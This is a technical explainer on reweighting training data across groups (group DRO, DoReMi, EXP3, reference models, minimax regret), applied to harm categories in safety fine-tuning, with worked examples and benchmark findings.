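| Model size | Baseline loss | Proxy loss (scaling) | Main model loss (resampling) | Domains where proxy beat baseline | Domains where main model beat baseline |
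|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280M | 2.32 | 2.27 | 2.13 | 19 | 22 |
| 510M | 2.08 | 2.18 | 2.06 | 0 | 15 |
| 760M | 1.97 | 2.10 | 1.94 | 0 | 17 |
| 1B | 1.87 | 2.02 | 1.83 | 0 | 19 |

At 1 billion parameters, the proxy was worse than the baseline on every domain, yet its weights still produced a better main model. Xie and colleagues suspect that loss scaling is responsible and suggest trying a version of group DRO that resamples, but they did not isolate the cause. The proxy's weights changed throughout training, while the main model used their fixed averages from the start, which could explain some of the gap.

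*Commute Your Domains* (2025) treats sampling and loss weighting as mathematically equivalent but reports that sampling performs better in practice. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should set the two separately. In its analysis, the loss weights define the training objective, and the number of draws from each group controls the noise in the gradient estimate. For a fixed batch size, the noise is lowest when each group's draws are proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its gradients. If all groups are equally noisy, this is ordinary resampling. If one group is twice as noisy as the rest, it should get twice as many draws for the same weight, with a smaller multiplier on each example to compensate.

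Salmani and colleagues' result on multipliers conflicts with group DRO. In linear regression, the best multiplier for a domain is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise in its labels, so a domain with four times the variance gets a quarter of the weight. Noisy labels also raise a domain's loss, and group DRO would respond by giving that domain more weight. They tested their methods only on linear and logistic regression, so the details may not carry over to language models, but a harm category full of mislabelled answers would raise the same problem.

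The strongest case for loss scaling comes from pretraining experiments by Li and colleagues, in which doubling the multiplier on mathematics improved both test scores. Those gains show that scaling can beat equal multipliers on the same text, but not that it beats resampling at the same total weight.

Their results do allow a rough comparison of that kind. With seven parts general text to one part mathematics and a doubled multiplier, mathematics carried about 18% of the total weight in the loss. With three parts to one and equal multipliers, it carried about 20%. They ran both set-ups with three optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the model:

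| Optimiser | Doubled multiplier, 7:1 text (MMLU / GSM8K) | Equal multipliers, 3:1 text (MMLU / GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 32.03 / 31.24 | 31.98 / 37.07 |
| Muon | 32.27 / 38.59 | 32.16 / 43.67 |
| ActGD | 32.65 / 34.19 | 31.59 / 39.95 |

Resampling scored five to six points higher than loss scaling on mathematics with all three optimisers. On general knowledge, it scored about a point lower with ActGD and almost the same with the other two optimisers. These are single runs, and the resampled models saw twice as much mathematics text, which probably explains most of their lead. The case for loss scaling is therefore strongest when there is no more text to draw or when drawing more would cause too much repetition.

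Several other differences make this work hard to compare with DoReMi's result. Li and colleagues used two or three domains, and their automatic rule reached a ratio of about 2.4 to 1 between the two multipliers in its main test. DoReMi had 22 domains, and in the 1-billion-parameter run the highest average weight was roughly 800 times the lowest. Li and colleagues also kept the multipliers at 1 for the first 20,000 steps, the period when DoReMi's weights move most. Their rule lowers the weight of high-loss domains, whereas group DRO raises it. They measured benchmark scores, while Xie and colleagues measured the loss on each domain. Mild, steady multipliers could well help in Li and colleagues' setting while extreme, shifting weights do damage in DoReMi's.

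Neither experiment involved harm categories, and Li and colleagues warn against reading their gains as evidence of improved safety. Large weights are also hard to apply to small safety sets. Suppose 50 of 10,000 prompts concern weapons and the algorithm gives weapons the weight of 0.377 from the table. Over 10,000 draws, resampling would show the model each weapons prompt about 75 times, and the model could memorise them. Sampling in proportion to the data would show each prompt about once but with a multiplier of 75, so a single mislabelled answer could distort the model. A compromise is to draw weapons prompts 5% of the time with a multiplier of about 7.5, which shows each prompt ten times.

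### When each step shows only one group

The update needs every group's loss at every step, which is easy to get when each batch contains all the groups. Resampling makes this harder, because a group with a low weight may be missing from many batches. Measuring the losses also takes a lot of compute if it involves generating answers and having a judge label them, since every category then needs its own answers at every step.

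EXP3 is a version of the update for this situation. It comes from the study of bandit problems, which take their name from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In these problems a gambler must choose between several machines and sees only the payout of the one just played. At each step the algorithm draws one group using the current weights as probabilities, trains the model on it and observes its loss. It then estimates all the losses as

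$$\hat{L}_g = \begin{cases} L_g / p_g & \text{if the algorithm drew group } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and puts these estimates through the same exponential update.

The division by $p_g$ corrects for how often the algorithm draws each group. A group with probability $p_g$ contributes $L_g/p_g$ in a fraction $p_g$ of steps and zero in the rest, so its estimate averages $L_g$. Without the division, groups drawn more often would gain more weight at the same loss. Suppose weapons has a probability of 0.522 and a loss of 0.3, while self-harm has a probability of 0.129 and a loss of 0.9. The undivided losses would average 0.157 per step for weapons and 0.116 for self-harm, so the weight on weapons would keep growing relative to the weight on self-harm, even though self-harm has three times the loss.

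Sagawa and colleagues use the same correction in their proof. Their algorithm draws each of the $m$ groups with probability $1/m$, so they multiply the observed loss by $m$, which is where the factor of $m$ in their bound comes from.

The estimates are right on average but very noisy. Suppose the four categories start at equal weights and the step size is 1. If the algorithm draws self-harm, the estimated loss is $0.2/0.25 = 0.8$ and the category's weight jumps from 0.25 to 0.43, although it is the best-protected category. If it draws weapons, the estimate is 3.6 and the weight jumps to 0.92. With a step size of 0.05, the same draws would raise the weights to only 0.26 for self-harm and 0.29 for weapons, and the real differences between categories would emerge over many steps.

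The uniform share also has to be larger than in the full version. With four groups and a share of 0.001, a group's probability can fall to 0.00025. Drawing that group would then multiply its loss by 4,000, and a single draw could give it almost all the weight. A share of 0.1 limits the factor to 40, but at least 2.5% of the draws then go to each group, even if the model already performs well on it.

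The resampling version that Xie and colleagues suggest can be built with EXP3, which the safety training method Vulnerability-Aware Alignment uses. A simpler option, which Li and colleagues use, is to keep a running average of each group's loss and leave it unchanged when the group is missing from a batch. This avoids the huge estimates but relies on old measurements, so a category that the algorithm rarely draws could get much worse before its average changes.

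## Defining the groups

Group DRO can only move weight between prompts that have different labels, so a harm that the model handles badly gets no extra weight if it shares a label with many prompts that the model handles well.

### A weak subgroup inside a category

Suppose a safety set has two categories with equal weights, self-harm and fraud. One tenth of the self-harm prompts concern cutting, and the model answers 40% of those unsafely. Its unsafe rate on the other self-harm prompts is 2%. The rate for the whole category is

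$$0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 5.8\%$$

Fraud has an unsafe rate of 8%, so it counts as the worse category and gains weight. The table shows one update with a step size of 10, using unsafe rates in place of losses. The first version has the two original groups, and the second treats cutting as a separate group.

| | Cutting | Other self-harm | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 40% | 2% | 8% |
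| Two groups, starting weight | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Two groups, after one step | 4.5% | 40.1% | 55.5% |
| Three groups, starting weight | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Three groups, after one step | 94.1% | 2.1% | 3.8% |

With two groups, the weight on the cutting prompts falls, even though their unsafe rate is five times that of the fraud prompts. With the same model and prompts but three groups, the cutting prompts get nearly all the weight.

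More training doesn't solve this. Once the fraud rate drops below 5.8%, self-harm becomes the worse category, but nine tenths of its extra weight goes to prompts that the model already handles well. Even if training removed every unsafe answer to those prompts, the category's rate would fall only to 4%, and the model would still fail on 40% of the cutting prompts.

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models and found that refusal rates varied within broad risk categories. It drew 314 narrow categories from government regulations and company policies and grouped them into 45 broader ones. In the suicide and self-injury category, the models generally refused fewer requests about cutting than about suicide or eating disorders. Of the 45 broader categories, the models refused hate speech most consistently, but there were differences even there. All of them mostly refused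 to write hate speech about people's age, but many often complied when the target was gender, occupation or genetic information.

The weak spots also differed between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro was good at refusing to make automated decisions about people, except decisions about eligibility for education. Claude 3 Haiku refused most kinds of political persuasion but not political advertisements. A split that exposes a weak subgroup in one model may therefore not expose one in another.

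These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the benchmark has only about 18 prompts per narrow category. Many are the same request reworded in an uncommon dialect or with an appeal to authority, so a category may contain only about six separate requests. The result for cutting held across models, which makes it more convincing than a single model's score, but the models all answered the same few prompts.

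*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested open models on ToxiGen, a large set of hateful and harmless prompts about 13 demographic groups. Airavata, a small Indian model, gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of the hateful prompts overall. The rate was 9.0% for prompts about people with mental disabilities and 2.6% for prompts about Asian people. If hate were a single training category, group DRO would use the overall rate, not the separate rates for each demographic group.

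Al Hasan and Biswas's figures don't support their conclusion that models in general protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Airavata is the only model that clearly did worst on mental disability. DeepSeek-R1-7B did best on it, with a rate of 0.05%, and worst on prompts about Jewish people, at 0.59%. Most of the rates are well under 1%, where the choice of judge can matter more than the target of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with another. So protection can be uneven within a hate category, but the audit doesn't identify one subgroup that every developer should split off.

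Extra weight can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. Some of the prompts about Jewish people were from people talking about their own identity, and more refusal training on that subgroup could make the model refuse harmless prompts like these more often.

### Splitting and merging

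A group's average loss can never exceed the loss of its worst part. Splitting a group can therefore raise the worst-group loss but never lower it, and merging groups has the opposite effect. A developer could improve a model's worst-group score without changing the model, by merging its weakest category into a larger one.

Splitting a category also lowers the starting weights of the others, even though nobody has decided that they matter less. Under DoReMi's equal starting weights, four categories each get a quarter of the total. Splitting one of them into three makes six groups with a sixth each, so the split category rises to half the total and each of the other three falls to a sixth.

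How long this head start lasts depends on the losses. In the earlier example, the losses were 0.2 for self-harm, 0.9 for weapons, 0.4 for fraud and 0.3 for hate. If hate is divided into three parts that each have a loss of 0.3, then after one step with a step size of 1, hate has 44% of the weight instead of 21%, and weapons has 27% instead of 38%. After ten steps, weapons has more than 98% whether or not hate is divided. If all the losses were equal, the divided category would keep half the weight for the whole run. A uniform share also preserves some of the advantage. With a share of 0.2, the minimum weight for hate doubles from 5% to 10%, and the minimum for each of the other categories drops from 5% to 3.3%.

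The developer can avoid this by giving each part a third of the original category's starting weight, draws and uniform share. The split then makes a difference only once the parts' losses diverge, as intended.

### One prompt under three taxonomies

Most developers adapt their categories from an existing harm taxonomy, often one written for a moderation system, and these taxonomies disagree. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects the published definitions from 17 of them, so readers can compare how they would treat the same prompt.

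Suppose a user writes that they cut themselves most nights and asks how to stop the wounds getting infected. The table shows the category that best matches this message in each of three taxonomies, and the starting weight self-harm would have if a developer used that taxonomy's categories as training groups.

| Taxonomy | Number of categories | Closest match | Starting weight for self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
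| ShieldGemma (Google) | 4 | Dangerous content | 25%, shared with harm to other people |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 (Meta) | 14 | Suicide and self-harm, or specialised advice | 7% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 13 | Self-harm intent | 23%, over three labels |

ShieldGemma's categories would group the prompt with requests about hurting others, so the average could hide a weakness on self-harm. The prompt might not fit that category at all, because the definition covers prompts that contain or seek harmful content, and this user wants to avoid an infection. OpenAI's scheme has separate categories for people who say they are harming themselves, content that promotes self-harm, and instructions for it. This split is useful for training because someone in distress needs a different answer from someone asking for methods.

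Llama Guard's categories describe responses. An answer that encouraged cutting would count as self-harm, while an answer about treating wounds might count as specialised advice, which includes medical advice, so the prompt alone has no fixed category. This difficulty is common, since 104 of the 174 categories that Egal and Taskin examined describe what a model produces. A training group needs a label before the model has answered, so the developer has to rewrite definitions of bad answers as definitions of prompts.

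Other harms raise the same problem. *Lost in Localization* (2025) maps the categories of 11 moderation systems onto a single scheme. In its table, Microsoft's Azure has one category for hate, while Amazon's Bedrock has separate categories for hate and insults. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes the MLCommons taxonomy as the nearest thing to a standard, but notes that many organisations still use their own definitions. Adopting a standard would make results easier to compare, but it would not show that the categories are right for reweighting. None of these schemes has a separate category for cutting, and Zeng and colleagues have one only at their narrowest level.

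### Overlapping and wrong labels

Many prompts fit more than one category. BeaverTails, a public safety data set with 14 harm categories, allows several labels on one entry. A request for help blackmailing someone with their private photographs could count as a privacy violation, sexual content and extortion.

The simplest solution is to pick one label, but the rule for picking then decides which category gets help. If extortion always takes priority, the privacy category loses some of its most serious prompts and looks safer than it is. Another option is to count the prompt in every category it fits. Suppose fraud has 1,000 prompts, privacy has 200, and each has a weight of 0.25. A prompt in both gets

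$$\frac{0.25}{1000} + \frac{0.25}{200} = 0.0015$$

which is six times the weight of a prompt labelled only as fraud. If the model fails mainly on the shared prompts, they will also raise the loss of both categories at once, and both will gain weight because of the same failures. A third option is to treat every combination of labels as a separate group, but 14 labels have 16,383 possible combinations, and most would contain few prompts or none.

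The same prompts can also be labeled in more than one way. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes the two sets of labels in HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. One set has seven topics, such as cybercrime and harassment. The other separates direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. If a model failed mostly on requests inside longer scenarios, and these were spread evenly over the topics, no topic would have an unusually high failure rate, so reweighting by topic would not address the problem. A developer might also group prompts by how easily later fine-tuning undoes the model's protection.

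Wrong labels blur whatever differences exist. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts get a random label, in proportion to the size of each group. If $p_g$ is a group's true unsafe rate and $\bar p$ is the rate over all prompts, the developer will measure on average

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p_g + \varepsilon\,\bar p$$

With 30% of labels random, the gap between prompts about cutting, at 40%, and other self-harm prompts, at 2%, shrinks from 38 points to about 27. Cutting would still stand out, but a gap of three or four points could easily become too small to distinguish from noise. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *R&B*, consider the case where every label is random. They would not expect any mixing method to beat stratified sampling, which draws equally from every group, because all groups would contain the same blend.

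Labelling errors in practice are rarely random, and systematic errors can be worse than random ones. When a developer combines several data sets, the usual shortcut is to map each old category to a new one and move all its prompts together. *DANGERLENS* (2026), which tests models on eight kinds of hazard, assigns its prompts this way, without checking each one. If an old "violence" category contained the prompts about cutting, they would all move to the new violence group and be missing from the self-harm group.

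*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten incompatible labelling schemes in the data sets it reviewed, and calls its own mapping between them "a documented judgment, not a measurement". It keeps the original label beside the new one so that others can redo the mapping. Developers should also keep the original labels, because without them, splitting a merged label requires rereading the prompts.

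### "Other" and harms without a category

Some taxonomies have a category for harms that fit no other category. Nvidia's Aegis has "Other", HarmBench has "general harm", and Zeng and colleagues have "Other Unlawful/Criminal Activities". Such a group gives unusual harms some weight, but its average loss is hard to interpret because the prompts have little in common. Extra weight on the group would mostly go to whichever harm in it has the most examples.

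Mangled and unclassifiable prompts are also likely to end up in the leftover category. The topic groups of Oren and colleagues worked partly because they spread junk sentences across all the topics. A leftover category could instead collect the junk in one place, where its persistently high loss would keep raising the category's weight. Before increasing that weight, someone should read the prompts with the highest losses. If several concern the same harm, that harm should probably have its own category.

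Leaving a harm without a category is worse, because a developer who collects prompts by category may collect none for it. Zeng and colleagues compared their 45 broader categories with three earlier benchmarks. The most complete benchmark covered 32 of the 45, and HarmBench covered 12. All three left out non-consensual nudity and automated decisions about people, such as whether someone should get a loan.

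Egal and Taskin identify a less obvious gap. Many of the taxonomies they studied include child abuse, but only as something the model must not depict or assist. None has a category for a child who reveals that someone is hurting them, perhaps by mentioning an injury in passing while asking for help with homework.

Two researchers wrote five invented disclosures from children and sent them to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 responses contained the kind of open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when the child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret, but they did much worse when children mentioned their own situation indirectly. The test was small and the researchers scored the answers themselves, so it can't establish that the missing category caused the failures. Whatever the cause, reweighting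 could not correct these failures, because no group's loss would measure them. Adding such prompts to an existing child-abuse category might backfire if the model learned to refuse them.

New uses of models also create gaps in the list of groups. A list that was adequate for a chatbot may leave out much of what an AI agent, which takes actions as well as answering questions, can do wrong. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) adapts an older taxonomy to agents, adding a harm category for compliance, legal and auditability problems and new risks such as compromised plug-ins.

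### How fine the groups should be

All this seems to favour many narrow groups, and Xie and colleagues suggest that finer domains could increase the gains from DoReMi. They point out that it helped more on The Pile, which has 22 domains, than on GLaM, another pretraining collection, which has eight. This is weak evidence for finer groups, because the two collections contain different text and the baselines used different kinds of weights. Xie and colleagues also warn that with very fine domains, group DRO can put all the weight on a small set of worst-case examples. In the extreme case, every example is its own group, and training again focuses on the worst sentences in the data, many of which are junk.

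Narrow groups are also hard to measure. HarmBench has between 22 and 100 prompts per topic. With 18 prompts in each of 314 categories, and a true unsafe rate of 5% in every category, there is a 97% chance that at least one will show four or more unsafe answers, a rate of 22% or higher. Loss is also hard to measure during training, because a batch of 512 examples would include fewer than two per group on average, and the weights would depend largely on which examples were sampled. Giving a tiny group a large weight would also bring back the risk of memorisation.

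One compromise is to pull each small group's measured rate towards that of its broader category. If a subgroup has $n$ prompts, its adjusted rate is

$$\tilde p = \frac{n\,\hat p + k\,\hat p_{\text{parent}}}{n + k}$$

where $k$ sets how many prompts' worth of trust the broader category gets. With $k = 20$, a cutting subgroup that shows a 40% unsafe rate on 10 prompts gets an adjusted rate of 17%, and one that shows the same rate on 100 prompts gets 34%. Both are well above fraud at 8%, so cutting would still gain weight, but a subgroup with one unlucky answer would gain much less than it would from its raw rate. The same formula works for losses.

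Another option is to collect and audit data by narrow category but train on broad ones, splitting a category only when tests on new prompts confirm that the model does poorly on part of it. This requires keeping the narrow labels. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a safety data set of images and text, used 55 narrow categories to find varied examples but provides only the 15 broader ones as harm labels. Anyone who wants to train on the narrower groups would have to reconstruct them.

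Nor does a finer list settle which harms matter most, because group DRO ignores severity at any level of detail.

### Regrouping by clustering

A developer can let an algorithm find the groups instead of writing labels by hand. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) treats how to group the data and how to weight the groups as separate choices, and describes two automatic ways to form groups. The first turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clusters documents with similar embeddings. The second clusters examples by their gradients, so that each group contains examples that would change the model in similar ways.

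Ge and colleagues explain why gradients matter when defining groups. If a group contains examples whose gradients pull the model in different directions, weight meant for one kind of example partly goes to the other, and swapping some examples with another group would help both groups. In a good grouping, no such swap helps. Their analysis suggests using compact, well-separated clusters. In practice, they clustered embeddings, which take less compute to obtain than gradients, and tried different numbers of clusters.

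The table shows their results for text as final loss on held-out data, so lower is better. The last column uses their own reweighting method rather than group DRO. This method favours groups whose gradients reduce the average loss.

| Data set | Groups, original → new | Original groups, equal draws | New groups, equal draws | New groups, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | 38 → 30 | 2.591 | 2.454 | 2.381 |
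| Natural Instructions, test tasks | 60 → 100 | 2.877 | 2.871 | 2.859 |
| Dolly-15k | 8 → 7 | 2.788 | 2.761 | 2.765 |
| S1 reasoning | 54 → 10 | 0.7517 | 0.7449 | 0.7449 |

The new groups helped on all four data sets, even when they were sampled equally. Reweighting them added a clear gain on the first, a small one on the second and nothing on the other two. On most of the data sets, the choice of groups or weights made only a small difference, and where one mattered more, it was usually the groups. On three of the four, the loss fell and then rose as the number of clusters increased, and the best number ranged from 7 to 100.

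Regrouping could also make results worse. With Skill-It, an earlier reweighting method, the new groups raised the loss on the first data set from 2.632 to 2.812. The text models had only 125 million to 500 million parameters. All these figures are averages, so it's unclear from them whether the worst-off group improved.

For pretraining text, *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) starts with about 1,000 clusters, discards those that a classifier rates as low quality, and merges similar ones before setting the mixture. Discarding clusters this way makes sense for web pages but would be risky with harm data, because the classifier could rate prompts about a rare harm as low quality if they are full of slang and misspellings.

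Other features may separate hard examples better than meaning does. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment where clustering examples by how their loss changed over training worked much better than clustering by embeddings. In a self-harm category, clustering by loss might separate the prompts that the model learns slowly, even if their wording resembles the rest.

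It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to harm categories. Ge and colleagues used instructions, mathematical reasoning and captioned images, and *Nemotron-CLIMB* used pretraining text. Clusters of harmful prompts might reflect the prompts' language, length or source template rather than the kind of harm. The clusters are also unlabeled, so people would have to read each one before deciding how the model should answer its prompts.

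As a small first test, a developer could cluster the prompts inside one existing category and measure the unsafe rate in each cluster. In the self-harm example, a cluster made up mostly of prompts about cutting would stand out with an unsafe rate close to 40%. The developer should retest that cluster on fresh prompts before giving it its own weight.

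## Choosing the reference model

The groups' losses are not directly comparable, however a developer draws the groups, because some text is inherently harder to predict. On a page of random digits, the best any model can do is give each digit a probability of 0.1, which means a loss of 2.3 per digit. A group full of such text would have a high loss throughout training, and group DRO would keep giving it more weight even though this could not reduce the loss.

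The usual correction is to subtract the reference model's loss, which gives the excess loss:

$$E_g(\theta) = L_g(\theta) - L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

DoReMi updates the weights using the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the reference model's loss, instead of the raw loss. It counts negative differences as zero. On a group of random digits, both models have a loss of about 2.3, so the excess loss is close to zero and the group gains no weight.

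Real data domains differ greatly in predictability. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) estimated that a hypothetical 1.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 model would have a loss of 0.746 on GitHub and 2.125 on C4, a collection of web pages. With raw loss and a step size of 1, each update would roughly quadruple the weight on C4 relative to GitHub, even though the same training produced both losses.

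Harm categories could differ in the same way. If every weapons prompt in a safety set is answered with the same two-sentence refusal, the model will soon predict that refusal almost perfectly. If the self-harm prompts have long, individually written answers, their loss per token will stay higher, because there are many good ways to word a supportive reply. Weighting by raw loss would then give self-harm more weight even if the model were equally safe on both categories.

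The reference can be a weak language model, as long as it isn't much worse on some groups than on others. For each topic, Oren and colleagues used a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. They point out that such a baseline is good enough if its error is about the same on every topic, since a shared error cancels out. DoReMi uses a reference of the same size and design as the proxy model, to keep their losses on a similar scale.

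### Testing the two halves separately

Xie and colleagues tested whether DoReMi needs both parts of the excess loss by running two reduced versions on The Pile with 280-million-parameter models. One version used only the proxy's loss, which favours the hardest domains. The other used only the negative of the reference's loss, which favours the easiest. Models trained with either version's weights had lower average accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks than models trained with weights from the full method.

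The version with only the proxy's loss fails because a high loss can mean either that a domain is neglected or that it is unpredictable. In the version with only the reference's loss, the average loss on each domain is fixed, so the weight keeps moving towards the easiest domain however well the proxy already does there.

This supports subtracting a reference for pretraining domains, but it is one experiment. It didn't compare different references, and average accuracy doesn't show what happened to the worst-off domain.

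### Harms the reference also gets wrong

A high reference loss can mean that the text is unpredictable or that the reference model learned it badly. Subtracting the reference loss does not distinguish between the two. This may not matter much for pretraining text, but for harm categories it can hide the failures that a developer is looking for.

In the earlier example with four harm categories, weapons had by far the highest loss, and its weight rose from 0.25 to 0.377 in one step. Suppose the developer subtracts the losses of a reference model that handles three of the categories well but is as bad on weapons as the model in training.

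| | Self-harm | Weapons | Fraud | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's loss | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Reference's loss | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Excess loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Weight after 1 step, raw loss | 0.187 | 0.377 | 0.229 | 0.207 |
| Weight after 1 step, excess loss | 0.236 | 0.214 | 0.289 | 0.261 |
| Weight after 10 steps, excess loss | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.644 | 0.237 |

Weapons now has the lowest weight of the four categories, and its weight would be about 3% after ten steps if the losses stayed the same. The model is unchanged, so it is just as likely to be unsafe on weapons as before. But the excess loss on weapons is zero, as it would be if the model had fully learned the category.

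The opposite error can also occur if the reference model happens to be unusually good at fraud. Fraud then looks neglected and is given weight taken from the other categories.

Excess loss has an advantage if many answers in the weapons category are mislabelled. A reference trained on the same data would also have a high loss on those answers, and subtracting that loss would stop group DRO from putting heavy weight on bad data. The numbers in the table fit this explanation as well as the alarming one. To find out which is true, someone would have to read the weapons prompts and answers and check how the reference responds to them.

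### Repeating DoReMi with a new reference

An experiment by Xie and colleagues shows most clearly how much the reference matters in practice. They ran DoReMi several times on the GLaM collection. In the first round, they trained the reference on equal amounts of every domain. In each later round, they trained a new reference on data mixed according to the previous round's weights. They stopped after three rounds, when no weight changed by more than 0.001.

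The last column shows weights that GLaM's developers had tuned using results on downstream tasks. Xie and colleagues list weights for only six of the eight domains. The weights from the second and third rounds were the same to two decimal places.

| Domain | Round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3 | Change after round 1 | Tuned on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.10 | 0.22 | +0.12 | 0.27 |
| Filtered web pages | 0.44 | 0.51 | +0.07 | 0.42 |
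| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | +0.06 | 0.20 |
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| News | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Forums | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Changing the reference model more than doubled the weight on conversations and cut the weight on forums by three quarters. It also made the main model more accurate. Training on the first-round weights gave about the same accuracy as training on equal weights, while the second-round weights did about as well as the tuned ones. Matching the tuned mixture would require moving about 27% of the total weight after the first round, but only 10% after the second.

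The weights stopped changing much because each new reference model had trained on nearly the same mixture that DoReMi then returned. This makes the result self-consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that the model performs well on every domain. Forums and news ended with very little weight, which did no visible harm because the evaluation tasks didn't test either domain.

With harm categories, repeating the process could make the reference model's weaknesses worse. In the four-category example, weapons ends up with little weight, so a second reference trained on the new mixture would get fewer weapons prompts and probably have a higher loss on them. The excess loss for weapons would then stay at zero, and further rounds would not restore the category's weight. The weights could stabilize simply because every reference had the same weakness.

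### Minimax regret

Excess loss has a close relative in statistical theory. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing a model on each group with the best model of its kind for that group alone. The gap is called regret, and their method minimises the largest regret instead of the largest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[ L_g(\theta) - L_g^* \right]$$

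Here $L_g^*$ is the lowest loss that any model under consideration can reach on group $g$. (Statisticians also call regret the excess risk, as in the title of *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023), but it isn't the same as DoReMi's excess loss.)

Their main example has two groups of numbers. In one, every number is 0.1. In the other, each number is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model must predict both groups with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error.

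| Prediction | Loss on constant group | Loss on random group | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO would choose 0.6, because its worst loss is slightly lower. But almost all the loss on the random group is unavoidable, since even the best guess, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. Choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers the loss on that group by only 0.03 and raises the loss on the constant group by 0.21. Minimax regret chooses 0.3, which is halfway between the two groups' averages, 0.1 and 0.5.

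Regret makes it possible to say exactly what a reference model hides:

$$E_g(\theta) = \left[L_g(\theta) - L_g^*\right] - \left[L_g(\theta_{\text{ref}}) - L_g^*\right]$$

The excess loss is the model's regret minus the reference's regret. If the best possible loss on weapons were 0.2, both models in the example would have a regret of 0.7, so the excess loss would be zero. If the reference had the same regret on every group, excess loss and regret would produce the same weights before clipping.

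Regret is not always the better target, as Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge with a second example. Here are the losses of two candidate models, taking a small margin in their example to be 0.01:

| | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Model Y | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A third model has zero loss on group 1 but a loss of 1 on group 2, so it is no use as a compromise. It still sets the baseline for group 1, so minimax regret selects model X, whose loss is 0.01 lower than model Y's on group 1 but 0.5 higher on group 2. Group DRO selects model Y, which Agarwal and Zhang call "arguably the right choice" here. A specialist model that does extremely well on one harm category could distort safety training in the same way, by setting a standard that no generally useful model can meet.

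Their algorithm applies the familiar exponential update to regret, but it needs a best model for each group, so the computation grows with the number of groups. One variant would also put rare harms at a disadvantage, because it divides each group's regret by a number that is larger for rarer groups. It does this to keep uncertain estimates for rare groups from weakening the guarantees for common ones. In the version for squared error, that number would be 100 for a group making up 1% of the data and 2 for a group making up half, so the rare group would need 50 times as much regret to count as equally badly off.

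Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) give a further argument for regret in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*. If the labels are noisy, the natural aim is to predict the true average label for each input rather than fit the noise. They show that, for squared error, minimising the worst regret across groups is equivalent to minimising the worst distance from those averages, after subtracting the distance that remains under each group's best model. They also offer a faster method that avoids fitting a separate model to every group, and it gave comparable results on a set of celebrity photographs. Language models use logarithmic loss, so neither the equivalence nor the speed-up carries over automatically.

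### Predicting a target from scaling laws

A reference loss can also come from a formula. A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size $N$ and the amount of training data $D$:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

The constant $E$ is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other letters are constants to estimate for each domain. Xia and colleagues used this formula to set targets when they cut LLaMA 2 from 7 billion parameters to 1.3 or 2.7 billion and then trained the smaller models further. Their target for each domain was the loss that a LLaMA 2 model of the smaller size would have reached if Meta had trained it from scratch.

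When trained with the original proportions of seven pretraining domains, the 1.3-billion-parameter model ended with a loss below its target on GitHub and well above it on C4. Xia and colleagues then updated the proportions during training based on how far each domain's loss exceeded its target. C4's share rose from 15% to 49%, the remaining gaps became much more even, and accuracy on downstream tasks improved.

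The targets take little compute to produce, but they are uncertain. All the LLaMA 2 models were trained on the same amount of data, so the last term of the formula is constant and each domain has three unknowns. Xia and colleagues estimated these from three models, which leaves no spare data points to check the fit. The smallest of the three also has more than five times as many parameters as the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They warn that the predictions may be biased. If the target for a domain is too high, the model will reach it early and the domain will stop gaining weight, as would happen with a target from a weak reference model.

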